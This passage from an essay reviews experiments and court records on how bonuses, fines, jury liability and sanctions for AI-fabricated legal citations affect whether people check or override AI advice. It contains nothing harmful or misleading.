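Holstein and colleagues tried paying people to work independently. Their model starts from someone who can accept the AI's answer or solve the task alone. Let a be the probability that the AI is right and h the probability that the person would be right alone. Solving the task takes effort worth c, a right answer earns R, and a wrong one costs F. The person accepts the AI's answer if

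a ≥ h − c/(R + F).

Suppose the effort is worth 1p, a right answer earns 6p and a wrong one costs nothing. The person will then accept the AI's answer even if it is up to 17 percentage points less likely to be right than their own. A 6p penalty for wrong answers would halve this to about 8 points. Holstein and colleagues instead add a bonus b for solving a task correctly alone, which changes the rule to

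a ≥ h + (bh − c)/(R + F).

A bonus of c/h makes the person choose whichever answer is more likely to be right. That bonus is 2p for someone who would be right half the time. A larger bonus makes them work alone too often.

Holstein and colleagues recruited 180 people online and assigned 60 to each of three pay schemes. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each one, they saw the AI's suggestion and its confidence, and could either accept the suggestion or go to another screen and choose a category themselves. The AI was right on half of the images. The set included ten images that people usually get right but the AI got wrong, and ten for which the reverse was true. The maximum payout was £1.80 under every scheme.

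| | Accuracy pay only | Flat bonus | Targeted bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
| Bonus for solving it correctly alone | None | 3p | 6p if the AI's confidence was below 50%, otherwise none |
| Suggestions accepted, all images | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Suggestions accepted, images where people usually beat the AI | 22.1% | 15.4% | 13.1% |
| Suggestions accepted, images where the AI usually beats people | 73.4% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
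| Accuracy, all images | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy, images where people usually beat the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Chose to solve alone, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images finished, out of 30 | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses reduced overreliance, but participants found they could collect the flat one by copying the AI. They could look at its suggestion, click to solve the image alone, and enter the same answer, which earned them 6p instead of 3p if the AI was right. One participant said that even when the AI was correct, they would tend to "solve the task myself in order to receive the bonus". The flat-bonus group accepted the fewest suggestions but finished the most images, which also suggests copying. Some of the matching answers were probably honest agreement, since people with no bonus to collect also gave matching answers 17.3% of the time.

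The targeted bonus gave participants less to gain by copying the AI. It was available only when the AI had low confidence, and the AI was usually wrong on those images, so copying its answer would seldom have earned the bonus. When the AI was more confident, solving the image alone paid no more than accepting the suggestion. Participants on this scheme accepted 45.2% of suggestions when there was no bonus and 10.1% when there was one. The scheme requires an AI whose stated confidence is reliable. A bonus paid only for correct overrides could not be earned by copying, because repeating the AI's answer is not an override.

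The gains in accuracy are less certain than the published p-values suggest. Holstein and colleagues gave more weight to participants whose results were more precise, and their tests seem to count those weights as if they were extra participants. The targeted bonus raised overall accuracy by 0.09 standard deviations. With two groups of 60, that would normally give a t-statistic of about 0.5, but they report 5.04. On the images where people usually beat the AI, the gain was 0.25 standard deviations, which would give a t-statistic of about 1.4, below the roughly 2 needed for statistical significance. Overall reliance fell by more than one standard deviation under both bonuses, so that result is not in doubt.

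The experiment also provides little evidence about penalties or checking. Everyone earned something for accuracy and nobody lost money for a mistake, so it compares ways of dividing a reward. The bonus paid people to redo the task from scratch, with the AI's suggestion no longer on the screen. The targeted group reported a heavier mental load than the group with no bonus.

### Penalties for overtreatment

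In *Overcoming Medical Overuse with AI Assistance*, Wang, Wei and Xue (2024) combined AI advice with a penalty. They gave 120 Chinese medical students 20 prescribing questions from the question bank for the national licensing exam. Each question listed five drugs, only one of which was right. Students knew this and could prescribe one or two drugs, so prescribing two counted as overtreatment. They answered each question alone and then again after seeing advice from ChatGPT, which was right about 74% of the time on questions from the bank. Better prescriptions also earned more money for a charity that helps sick children.

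Each of the three pay schemes had 40 students. The penalty was lower pay, so nobody lost money on any question.

| | Flat pay | Pay per drug | Penalty for wrong or extra drugs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for the right drug alone | 3 yuan | 2 yuan | 6 yuan |
| Pay for the right drug and a wrong one | 3 yuan | 4 yuan | 4.5 yuan |
| Pay for one wrong drug | 3 yuan | 2 yuan | 1.5 yuan |
| Pay for two wrong drugs | 3 yuan | 4 yuan | 0 |
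| Overtreatment before AI advice | 24.3% | 58.1% | 26.0% |
| Overtreatment after AI advice | 16.0% | 42.9% | 9.8% |
| Right drug included, before AI advice | 56.3% | 67.3% | 66.1% |
| Right drug included, after AI advice | 77.3% | 82.5% | 77.5% |

Before the students saw any advice, the penalty did not reduce overtreatment compared with flat pay, and paying per drug more than doubled overtreatment. An employer who stopped paying per drug could therefore expect a large drop in overtreatment, but adding a penalty might reduce it little further.

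AI advice cut overtreatment by 8.3 percentage points under flat pay and by 16.2 points under the penalty. Wang and colleagues highlight the second reduction, a 62% drop, which is the effect of AI advice on students who already faced the penalty. The penalty may have made students more willing to drop a second drug once the AI had named the right one, but the difference between the two reductions is not statistically significant at the 5% level.

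The evidence that the penalty improved accuracy is also weak. Before seeing the advice, students who faced the penalty included the right drug more often than those on flat pay, but the difference was no longer significant once Wang and colleagues adjusted for ability and other characteristics. After the advice, the two groups included it about equally often. The students who faced the penalty were also further into their training, did worse on a test of reflective thinking and earned more from the experiment, which makes the groups harder to compare. Because students always saw AI advice before giving their second answer, some of the improvement between answers may have come from thinking again rather than from the advice.

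Students changed their answers in line with the AI's advice in 47% to 49% of cases under all three schemes. These figures combine right and wrong advice, so the penalty might still have made them better at spotting the AI's mistakes.

Later research has studied qualified doctors reading real scans. *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026) compares how accurately 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI predictions, so it tests the effect of the AI, not of pay. It measures their accuracy against the average opinion of five expert radiologists. A hospital that wanted to fine radiologists for mistakes would need a similar standard, but having five experts read every scan would be impractical.

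### Fines for wrong answers

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) is the closest test of a fine. Participants answered six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always reply that they didn't know. Some had access to advice from a language model, which was nearly always wrong on these questions. In three experiments with 2,508 people in total, some participants also gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for "I don't know". Someone who copied the AI every time would have lost about 60 cents.

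The table shows how the results changed when money was at stake.

| | Stakes explained once, AI on request | Stakes repeated before each question, AI on request | Stakes repeated before each question, AI advice always shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know", with AI | 1% → 2% | 2% → 8% | 1% → 7% |
| "I don't know", without AI | 17% → 21% | 32% → 41% | 35% → 39% |
| Right answers, with AI | 10% → 17% | 11% → 16% | 7% → 14% |
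| Questions on which people asked the AI, out of six | 5.4 → 4.9 | 5.3 → 4.5 | Does not apply |

When money was at stake, people consulted the AI somewhat less and got more answers right. But people with the AI still said "I don't know" far less often than people without it. Marcoccia and colleagues had expected the AI to weaken the effect of the stakes on people's willingness to say this, but they found no evidence that it did.

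Repeating the stakes before each question may have made a difference. When participants read about them only once, at the start, the money had no significant effect on how often they said "I don't know". However, that experiment also asked them to rate their confidence after each answer, which may have encouraged guessing and could also explain the result. Still, a fine mentioned only in a staff handbook could plausibly have less effect than one shown on the screen.

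The fine probably did not have a larger effect because participants had misplaced confidence in the AI. When the gain and the loss are equal, answering is worthwhile for anyone who thinks they are more than 50% likely to be right. Participants with AI and money at stake rated their confidence at 73.5 on average. If that rating is read as a percentage, they expected to gain by answering, and would have until the fine reached about 28 cents. Telling them how often the AI was wrong might have worked better than nearly tripling the fine.

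Because the same participants faced both the fine and the reward, the experiments do not show which of the two changed their behaviour. The participants also had little besides their memory of the film to check the AI against. Marcoccia and colleagues describe related experiments by Shaw and Nave, who secretly varied an AI's accuracy. People who consulted the AI when it was wrong became less accurate and more confident, and incentives did not eliminate either problem.

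### Penalties for relying on AI

Some workers have reason to fear looking bad for following the AI, even when it is right. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, Almog (2025) paid 450 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork $10 each to sort 50 blurred photographs from the same collection that Holstein and colleagues used. Workers first chose a category for each photograph, then saw a recommendation from an AI that was right 85% of the time. If it differed from their answer, they could switch.

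A human resources specialist scored the workers afterwards, and 30% of them would get an offer to repeat the job for $20. For a third of the workers, the specialist saw only how accurate their final answers were. For the rest, the specialist also saw how often they had switched to the AI's answer. Almog told all the workers what the specialist would see, and that the specialist had instructions to pick those likely to be most accurate in another session with the AI.

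When the specialist could see their reliance on AI, workers switched answers on 26.2% of images, compared with 30.5% when the specialist could not. Their accuracy was 76.4% instead of 79.1%, or between one and two extra mistakes in 50 images. They spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate, and the workers were no better at choosing when to follow the AI. Almog calculated that randomly undoing 14% of the switches in the other group would have reduced the gain from AI advice by almost exactly the same amount as making reliance visible did.

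Raees and Papangelis mention confidence in one's own ability and a general aversion to algorithms among the reasons people reject AI advice. Almog's experiment adds another reason, concern about what others will think. Even workers who learned that the specialist already knew about their good track record cut their use of the AI just as much as the others did.

The workers had some reason to worry about using the AI. Almog later asked returning workers to score other workers' records, and paid them more if the person they were then paired with was accurate. They still gave people lower scores for using the AI. Three extra switches to the AI's answer lowered a person's score slightly more than one wrong answer did.

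In Almog's model, a worker who wants the best score from evaluators like these should switch to the AI's answer only if they are less than about 49% sure of their own. If the evaluators cared only about accuracy, the worker should switch whenever they were less than 85% sure. A worker who is 70% sure would therefore keep an answer that is less likely to be right than the AI's.

A bank that disciplined its loan officers for agreeing with the AI too often would create similar pressure. Unlike a fine for mistakes, a penalty for agreement applies even when the AI is right. Agreement is also a poor sign of laziness when the AI is accurate. If the AI is wrong on 1% of files and a check catches 75% of its errors, an officer who checks 400 files will override three of them on average. An officer who reads nothing could reach the same number by overriding three at random.

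The size of the loss depends on how good the AI is. The first answers of Almog's workers were all less accurate than the AI's, so using it less was almost certain to hurt them. Making reliance visible might do less harm, or even some good, where people are better than the AI but tend to follow it anyway.

### Frequent errors, small sums and short sessions

The AI in these experiments was wrong far more often than most systems a bank or hospital would want to use. The error rate was 15% in Almog's experiment, about 26% for the medical students, 40% for the fact-checkers, 50% in Holstein and colleagues' experiment and close to 100% for the film questions. If a 6p reward for accuracy is just enough to make someone check an AI that is wrong half the time, the same person would need £3 to check one that is wrong 1% of the time. So a bonus that changes behaviour in the laboratory could be far too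 small at work.

The sums were also tiny compared with a lawsuit or the loss of a professional licence. Participants in Holstein and colleagues' study could earn at most £1.80 for their answers, and those in the film experiments could lose at most 60 cents. Large penalties might make people check much more. They might also lead people to hide mistakes, override the AI blindly or avoid using it, and these experiments can't show how often that would happen.

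Bonuses are an imperfect substitute for fines because someone who feels losses more strongly than gains may respond more to a fine. None of these experiments compares a bonus with a fine of the same size. The experimenters also knew the right answers and could penalize every error, whereas an employer may discover only a few errors, and only years later.

A bonus that keeps people alert for five minutes may not do so for two years, because behaviour can change over much longer periods than an experimental session. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology*, followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. At first, the radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI reported, but by the second year they rejected only 12%. They may have learned that the AI was reliable or become less careful,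 and the fall in rejections alone does not show which.

Most of these experiments also measure whether people accepted the AI's advice, not whether they checked it first. Response times provide a little evidence about checking. Almog's workers took about ten seconds to decide what to do when the AI disagreed with them, and making their reliance visible did not significantly change that. A more direct test would give people evidence to open, such as the payslips in a loan file, and record whether they opened it before they signed. Some would face a fine for mistakes, and others could earn an equal bonus for avoiding them.

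## Mock-jury studies: whom people blame when AI-assisted decisions go wrong

What a mistake costs a doctor depends on whether the patient sues, whether a jury would find the doctor at fault, and how much it would award. Most American malpractice claims never reach a jury, but Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021), in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, point out that both sides negotiate settlements with the likely verdict in mind. Jurors' views therefore affect what a doctor can expect to lose by following wrong AI advice and by overriding right advice. If the loss from overriding right advice is much larger, the penalties favour agreeing with the AI. Few real malpractice cases have involved medical AI so far, so researchers ask people to judge invented ones.

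### Accepting or rejecting treatment advice

In March 2020, Tobia and colleagues asked about 2,000 US adults to judge the treatment of a woman with ovarian cancer. Her hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The AI recommended either the standard dose of 900 mg or a nonstandard dose of 4,500 mg, and the doctor either accepted the advice or gave the other dose. The treatment harmed the patient in all four versions. Each participant read one version and rated, from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

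In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024 with new samples in the US and Germany. They included German physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts. Higher ratings in the table mean less blame.

| Doctor's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, repeat | German adults | German physicians |
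|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepts advice to give the nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejects advice to give the nonstandard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejects advice to give the standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |
| Participants analysed | 1,356 | 1,202 | 1,358 | 248 |

In the 2020 ratings, the doctor scored 1.22 points higher for giving the dose the AI had recommended, whether or not it was the standard dose. Giving the standard dose added 0.68 points, so agreeing with the AI counted for nearly twice as much as following normal practice. These results don't support legal scholars' earlier warning that doctors would be safest giving standard care whatever the AI recommended.

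A doctor who receives advice to give standard care has the most to gain from accepting it unread. Tobia and colleagues treat advice as wrong if accepting it led to harm, and as right if rejecting it led to harm. Following wrong advice to give the standard dose scored 5.77, while overriding right advice to give it scored 3.87. With nonstandard advice, accepting still scored higher, but by a smaller margin.

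The four decisions ranked in the same order among US adults in the repeat study, which Tacconelli and colleagues take as evidence that the pattern is stable. But the advantage of agreeing with the AI shrank from 1.22 points to 0.42, although Tobia and colleagues had predicted that it would grow as medical AI became more common. Some of the drop may come from using a different survey panel and from losing more participants to incomplete answers and failed attention checks.

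German physicians rated doctors who agreed with the AI more favourably, by an average of 0.5 points, so a legal system that relies on medical experts may also favour such doctors. These physicians were more lenient overall and showed no clear preference for the standard dose. However, they worked at four university hospitals and may differ from the experts whom courts appoint. Among German adults, the advantage for doctors who agreed with the AI was only about 0.2 points.

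Tacconelli and colleagues also conclude that people judge accepting and rejecting nonstandard advice about equally. They treat two ratings as equivalent if they differ by less than half a standard deviation, or about 0.8 points for the US sample. This margin is generous, since ratings for accepting and rejecting standard advice differed by only 0.71 points in the same sample.

### Missing what the AI found

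A rating of 4.74 doesn't show whether someone would vote against the doctor. Grayson Baird, Michael Bernstein and colleagues at Brown University, Seton Hall University and Penn State tested that more directly. They described a patient or family suing a radiologist over a missed brain bleed or cancer, and asked people whether the radiologist had met the duty of care. A "no" counted as siding with the plaintiff. The radiology news site AuntMinnie, in *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, gives the results for 652 people who judged the brain bleed case and 682 who judged the cancer case.

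| What participants read about the AI | Sided with the plaintiff, brain bleed | Sided with the plaintiff, cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI involved | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and 1% of the scans it clears are abnormal | 34.0% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, but 50% of its alarms are false | 48.8% | 73.1% |

One group read about a radiologist who worked without AI, so these results can distinguish a reward for agreeing with the AI from a penalty for disagreeing with it. They mostly show a penalty. People blamed a radiologist who missed a bleed that the AI had found much more than one who had no AI, but they did not blame a radiologist significantly less when the AI missed the bleed too. Tobia and colleagues had no group without AI, so the doctors in their study who followed the AI may have looked good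 only by comparison with those who rejected it.

Telling participants the AI's error rate helped the radiologist in both situations. In Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), Bernstein suggests that people tend to think of AI as magic and become more forgiving once they learn that it makes mistakes. But the 1% figure describes a very reliable system, so some participants may have reasoned that a bleed even this AI missed must have been hard to see. If so, agreeing with the AI will become a better defence as AI improves. The experiment used only one value of each error rate, so it can't distinguish these explanations. In the cancer case, the effects of giving the error rates were small enough to be due to chance, if the groups were of similar size.

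When doctors can more easily defend mistakes that the AI also made, they have less reason to check scans it has cleared. Suppose that 1% of those scans contain a bleed, a careful reading catches 80% of them, and one missed bleed in 20 leads to a lawsuit worth $1 million. If jurors side with the plaintiff half the time, a careful reading saves $200 per scan in expected damages. If hearing the error rate lowers that share to 34%, the saving falls to $136.

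Liability gives the radiologist a strong reason to go along with an AI's alarm. If the expected damages for acting on a false alarm were a tenth of those for dismissing a true one, a radiologist who cared only about liability would dismiss an alarm only when more than 91% sure that it was false. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Baird says that patients then face unnecessary scans, tests and worry. None of these experiments measured how jurors would judge harm from acting on a false alarm. That harm could be serious in a stroke case, where a wrongly reported bleed might lead the treating doctor to withhold a drug the patient needs.

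### Reading the scan twice

The same team then tested whether evidence of extra care could protect a radiologist who had overridden the AI. They gave 282 people the brain-bleed case, in which the AI correctly flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly cleared it. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result, and reached the same wrong conclusion each time.

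*AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026), from the website of *The American Journal of Managed Care*, reports that 106 of 142 people (nearly 75%) found a breach of duty when the radiologist did one reading, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist did two. With samples of this size, the true difference is probably between 11 and 33 percentage points. The 53% is close to the 56% in the earlier experiment for a radiologist without AI, so the second reading seems to have removed most of the extra blame for disagreeing with the AI.

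The extra reading did not help this patient, so participants were giving the radiologist credit for the effort itself. One simple explanation is that two readings sound more careful than one. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* suggests that a single reading may look like passive deference to the AI, but the radiologist in the single-reading version had disagreed with the AI. The two versions also differed in whether the radiologist formed an opinion before seeing the AI's result, so either difference could have affected participants' judgments.

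Giving people credit for visible effort can encourage real checking. Bernstein and colleagues expect an independent first reading to reduce automation bias and improve accuracy, though they did not test this. In AJMC's *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), Bernstein describes a trade-off between longer reading times and lower liability, which each practice has to weigh.

The same credit can also encourage sham checks. Suppose one scan in 10,000 leads to a lawsuit like this one, with $1 million at stake. Cutting the plaintiff's chance of winning from 75% to 53% saves about $22 per scan. If a genuine first reading takes $40 worth of a radiologist's time, the legal protection alone doesn't justify it. Opening the image for a few seconds and recording "no bleed" costs almost nothing, and would earn the same protection if jurors believed the record. The same problem arises in De Chiara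 and colleagues' model when a court can establish that a check took place but not what it revealed.

The story presented the first reading as fact, so participants had no reason to doubt it. In a real trial, the plaintiff's lawyer could ask for the software's time records. These would expose the most obvious faking, much as internal documents revealed the 1.2-second reviews at Cigna, but a radiologist could still leave an image open for five minutes without studying it. It is also unknown whether a second reading would help a radiologist when the AI had missed the bleed too, which is when independent checking matters most.

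### Blaming the AI itself

People can also blame the AI, its developer or the victim, which affects how much the user has to pay. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) asked 199 Americans to divide fault in two of four invented cases among the victim, the person using the AI, the company that deployed it and the AI system. About 36% assigned some fault to the AI system in at least one case. The researchers then explained that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked everyone to divide the fault again.

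In one case, an editor gives an author's unpublished manuscript to an AI system, which later reveals the manuscript's contents. Three participants gave identical answers at first but then redistributed the AI's 15% share differently.

| | First answer of all three | Participant A, second answer | Participant B, second answer | Participant C, second answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim | 10% | 10% | 12% | 25% |
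| Company | 40% | 55% | 47% | 30% |
| User | 35% | 35% | 41% | 45% |
| AI system | 15% | – | – | – |

If the loss were $100,000 and each party paid for its own share, the editor would owe $35,000 under A's answer and $45,000 under C's. The company would owe $55,000 under A's answer and $30,000 under C's, so the victim would receive $15,000 less under C's. An answer like C's gives users more reason to check the AI but gives its supplier less reason to improve it.

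In 73% of the answers that had blamed the AI, some of the AI's share of the fault moved to the user or the victim. Scaling up everyone's fault in proportion, as B did, is enough to produce such a shift. In 27%, or only about 7% of all answers, the user or victim ended up with more than a proportional share. Some of those participants may have just changed their minds, since Nguyen and colleagues had no comparison group that answered twice without the new information.

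Nguyen and colleagues suggest making careless users and deployers of generative AI each liable for the victim's whole claim, so that the victim can collect from the company if the user can't pay. Under this rule, sympathetic jurors might invent a little fault for a wealthy company to make it pay. When mock jurors learned of such a rule and saw how their answers affected the payments, they hardly changed their findings. However, they did not know whether the user could pay, so they had little reason to distort their findings.

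### From mock verdicts to doctors' decisions

Participants in these experiments read a short description of a case and decided alone, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and then deliberate. Expert witnesses might shrink the differences by persuading jurors that the bleed was hard to see, whatever the AI had found. Deliberation could enlarge them. If juries of 12 people like those in the double-reading experiment adopted their initial majority view, with ties split evenly between the two sides, the plaintiff would win about 96% of cases after one reading and 58% after two. The gap would be 38 percentage points between juries, compared with 22 between individuals.

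Researchers have little to compare the mock verdicts with. According to Penn State, most malpractice cases settle out of court and out of the public record, and those that go to trial take years. The experiments are therefore better evidence about which facts make jurors harsher than about how often a doctor would lose in court.

All the stories also begin after the harm has happened, whereas a doctor deciding whether to follow the AI can still prevent it. Suppose following the AI would harm the patient 20% of the time and overriding it 5% of the time. If every harmed patient sued, and juries sided with the patient in 50% of cases where the doctor had agreed with the AI and 73% where the doctor had disagreed, a doctor would have a 10% chance of losing a lawsuit by following the AI and a less than 4% chance by overriding it. Juries' harsher treatment of doctors who disagreed would change a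 self-protective doctor's decision only if the two risks of harm were closer together.

Some doctors worry about that penalty. In *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, 21 of 65 radiologists said they worried about their legal position when they overrode the AI. Only four admitted to looking less carefully at scans the AI had cleared, though people may not notice or report such a change.

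Hospitals can write similar penalties into their own rules. *Exploration and practice of AI-enabled smart caregiver-free ward* describes a Shenzhen hospital where clinicians are liable for harm if they override a correct AI recommendation or skip a mandatory verification procedure. When the clinician and the AI are both wrong, liability is divided after a review. A clinician who completes the procedure may therefore run less risk of liability by agreeing with the AI than by overriding it.

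Greater responsibility does not necessarily make doctors more accurate, according to an experiment by Liu and Wu (2026), *Impact of Responsibility Allocation Structures on Diagnostic Quality in AI-Assisted Diagnosis*. In it, 96 licensed physicians diagnosed ten written cases, first alone and then with advice from ChatGPT. Physicians who read that they bore full responsibility got 59.6% right, compared with 59.2% for a control group. They may have assumed they were responsible anyway, and the statement carried no real penalty. Those who read that they shared responsibility equally with the AI's developers got 49.6% right, but the difference from the control group was not statistically significant.

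A fourth group received reminders of their responsibility when they disagreed with the AI, and got 71.7% right. Each group had only 24 physicians, so the size of that gain is uncertain. The reminders could not help when a physician and the AI made the same mistake, because the software then moved to the next case.

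## Court records: fines on lawyers for unchecked AI citations

American judges have been penalizing lawyers for unchecked AI output since 2023. Their published orders form a large record of what real people have paid for failing to check, whereas mock jurors judge invented doctors.

Lawyers support their written arguments, called briefs, by citing earlier court decisions. AI chatbots that help write briefs sometimes invent these decisions, with plausible names, dates and quotations. A lawyer can check whether a case exists in a minute or two by typing its citation into a legal database. For this kind of error, c is low and q is close to 1, and a lawyer who checks will seldom mistake a real case for a fake one. Confirming that a real case supports the argument takes longer, because someone has to read it.

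An invented case in a brief is strong evidence that nobody looked it up, because a proper lookup would have shown that it didn't exist. An employer usually learns less from a mistake. A careful radiologist, for example, might still miss a brain bleed. The lookup has to be in a database of real decisions, because ChatGPT can wrongly confirm a case it invented, as it did when one lawyer asked whether such a case was real.

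Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who signs a brief certifies that they believe, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in the law. A lawyer's signature is no better proof of checking than a loan officer's, but a judge can impose a penalty if the certification is false.

### From $5,000 to $110,000

The first well-known case was *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's request to dismiss their client's injury claim. They cited nine cases that did not exist. *AI Hallucination Cases*, Charlotin's online database of court decisions, records that the lawyers stood by the cases when challenged and submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge ordered the lawyers and their firm to pay a total of $5,000 and to write to their client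 and to each judge named as the author of a fake opinion.

Later fines were mostly smaller. *Harboring No Hallucinations* (Rodriguez, 2026) collected 50 federal decisions, up to November 2025, on whether to penalize lawyers under Rule 11 for AI-generated falsehoods. Judges imposed penalties in 43 of them. Fines on individual lawyers ranged from $250 to $7,500, and the median total in the 31 cases with a fine was $2,000. The median was the same for the 15 fines up to mid-July 2025 and the 16 after that, so fines did not become noticeably harsher, even as judges complained that earlier ones had not worked.

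In December 2025 the Oregon Court of Appeals fined a lawyer $2,000 for a brief containing two fabricated citations and a false statement of law (Lagesen, 2025, *Ringo v. Colquhoun Design Studio, LLC*). The court charged $500 for each invented citation and $1,000 for each made-up quotation or legal rule. Chief Judge Lagesen based the amounts on what other courts had done and described them as reasonable for a first offence.

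The court did not always impose the full fine under its formula. In *Doiban v. Oregon Liquor & Cannabis Commission*, a brief contained at least 15 fabricated citations and nine fabricated quotations, which meant a fine of at least $16,500, but the judges capped it at $10,000. According to extracts from the opinion quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *$10K Fine for Lawyer Who Filed Brief Apparently Containing Many Hallucinations* (2026), their reasons included the lawyer's detailed explanation and new office procedures. He had also responded to the court before it announced the formula.

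The largest American penalty so far came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal case in Oregon about a family winery. NWSidebar's *Parade of Horribles* (2026), from the Washington State Bar Association, describes three briefs, filed over five months, with 15 fake citations and eight fabricated quotations. Nine days after *Ringo*, the judge used the state court's formula to set a fine of $15,500. He then added $94,704.38 for the other side's legal fees, bringing the total to $110,204.38. Vaquill's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), a legal-data company's summary of the two orders, gives this breakdown.

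The judge in *Couvrette* explained why he went beyond the formula. "Attorneys weigh risks and rewards for a living", he wrote, and a lawyer who knows the fine for citing a fake case might decide that the time saved is worth it. In the economic models, a clerk or loan officer makes the same calculation.

| Case | Final order | False material | Fine | Opponent's fees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Mata* | June 2023 | Nine cases | $5,000 | None |
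| *Ringo* | December 2025 | Two citations, one statement of law | $2,000 | None |
| *Doiban* | March 2026 | At least 15 citations and nine quotations | $10,000 | None |
| *Couvrette* | March 2026 | 15 cases and eight quotations | $15,500 | $94,704.38 |
| *Williams v. Honl* | April 2026 | Quotations or legal claims attributed to six real cases | None | $8,044.25 |

### Fees, dismissal and professional discipline

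A fine goes to the court, while a fee award compensates the opponent for dealing with the false material. Fee awards can be much larger. Rodriguez lists eight awards of known amount, from $1,485 to $85,567.75, with a median of about $5,700.

In *Williams v. Honl*, Lagesen (2026) ordered a fee award instead of a fine, which would have been at least $6,000 under the formula. The opponent's lawyer and her assistant had spent about 23 hours responding to a brief in which six of the nine cases did not support what the brief attributed to them. They spent some of that time searching for quotations that did not exist. A fee award depends on how long the opposing side works and what its lawyers charge, so two equally careless lawyers can pay very different amounts.

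Courts can also dismiss the case, which mainly punishes the client. The plaintiffs in *Couvrette* were seeking $12 million, according to the ABA Journal, and lost their claims for good. The judge found that the lead plaintiff shared responsibility and had probably used AI to draft the briefs herself. In *Williams*, the court refused to dismiss the appeal because the client had no part in the fabrications. In June 2026 the Oregon Supreme Court dismissed a petition over false citations. The plaintiffs had responded to a warning about them in less than 12 hours with a declaration that contained at least four more (OPB, *Oregon Supreme Court dismisses petition because of false AI-generated legal citations*, 2026).

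Many lawyers fear losing their licence more than being fined. Judges can refer a lawyer to the state bar, which can suspend them. A Colorado lawyer who used ChatGPT and then falsely blamed an intern served a 90-day suspension. A lawyer earning $150,000 a year would lose about $37,000 in income over that period, many times the usual fine. In a Florida case, the lawyer also had to attach the court's order to any new complaint he filed in that federal district for two years, so that opponents and judges would know about his record.

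Courts divide the cost among lawyers who share a case, but those who did not write the brief usually pay less. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, the lawyer who wrote a filing with eight fake cases paid $3,000, and two who had only signed it paid $1,000 each. The local lawyer in *Couvrette* did not sign the briefs but had to pay 15% of the fee award, or $14,205.66, because he had exercised no oversight. The judge added that a local lawyer does not ordinarily have to verify a colleague's citations.

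### How candour changes the sanction

Several courts have said that lawyers made their penalties worse by how they responded when someone noticed the fake citations. The judge in *Mata* found bad faith partly because the lawyers had made misleading statements to him. In *Couvrette*, the lawyers deleted the fake cases but left the unsupported legal claims in place, which the judge called an attempted cover-up. According to Vaquill, a federal appeals court that fined a lawyer $2,500 in *Fletcher v. Experian* said she would probably have received a lighter penalty if she had been more forthcoming.

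Suppose a lawyer discovers a fabricated citation after filing and thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone else will notice. If the fine is $5,000 whether or not the lawyer confesses, staying silent has an expected cost of $2,500 and confessing costs $5,000. Confessing would be cheaper only if the court fined lawyers less than half as much for errors they report as for errors someone else finds.

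Leniency is harder to justify when a lawyer confesses only after being caught. A late confession may still save the court time and help it understand what happened. But if a late apology reliably halves the fine, a lawyer deciding whether to check a brief risks only half the fine. In *Doiban*, the opposing lawyer pointed out the fake citations in April 2025, and the lawyer who had filed them said nothing about them until the judges questioned him in November. The court criticized the delay but reduced the fine partly because of his eventual explanation.

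### The break-even fine for a brief

Suppose that checking the citations in a brief takes $600 of a lawyer's time, that 5% of unchecked briefs contain a fabricated citation, and that opponents or judges discover half of those fabrications. These numbers are assumptions, as nobody has measured them for ordinary legal practice. A lawyer who skips the check would pay a fine for one brief in 40. A $5,000 fine would therefore average $125 per brief, so skipping the check would save the lawyer an average of $475 per brief.

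If the check catches every fabrication, it becomes worthwhile when the fine reaches

$600/(0.05 × 0.5) = $24,000.

That is more than three times the largest individual fine in Rodriguez's sample. Under Oregon's formula, a fine that large would require about 16 fake cases and 16 false quotations from real cases.

The expected cost may be even lower, because discovery does not always lead to a fine. Vaquill counted 587 decisions involving American lawyers in Charlotin's database by October 2026, and only 158 recorded a payment of more than $1. If 27% of discoveries led to a $5,000 fine and the rest to no payment, the expected cost would be about $34. Some entries may be incomplete, though, and a warning or referral can hurt a lawyer without directly costing them money.

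The table shows how the break-even amount changes with the assumptions.

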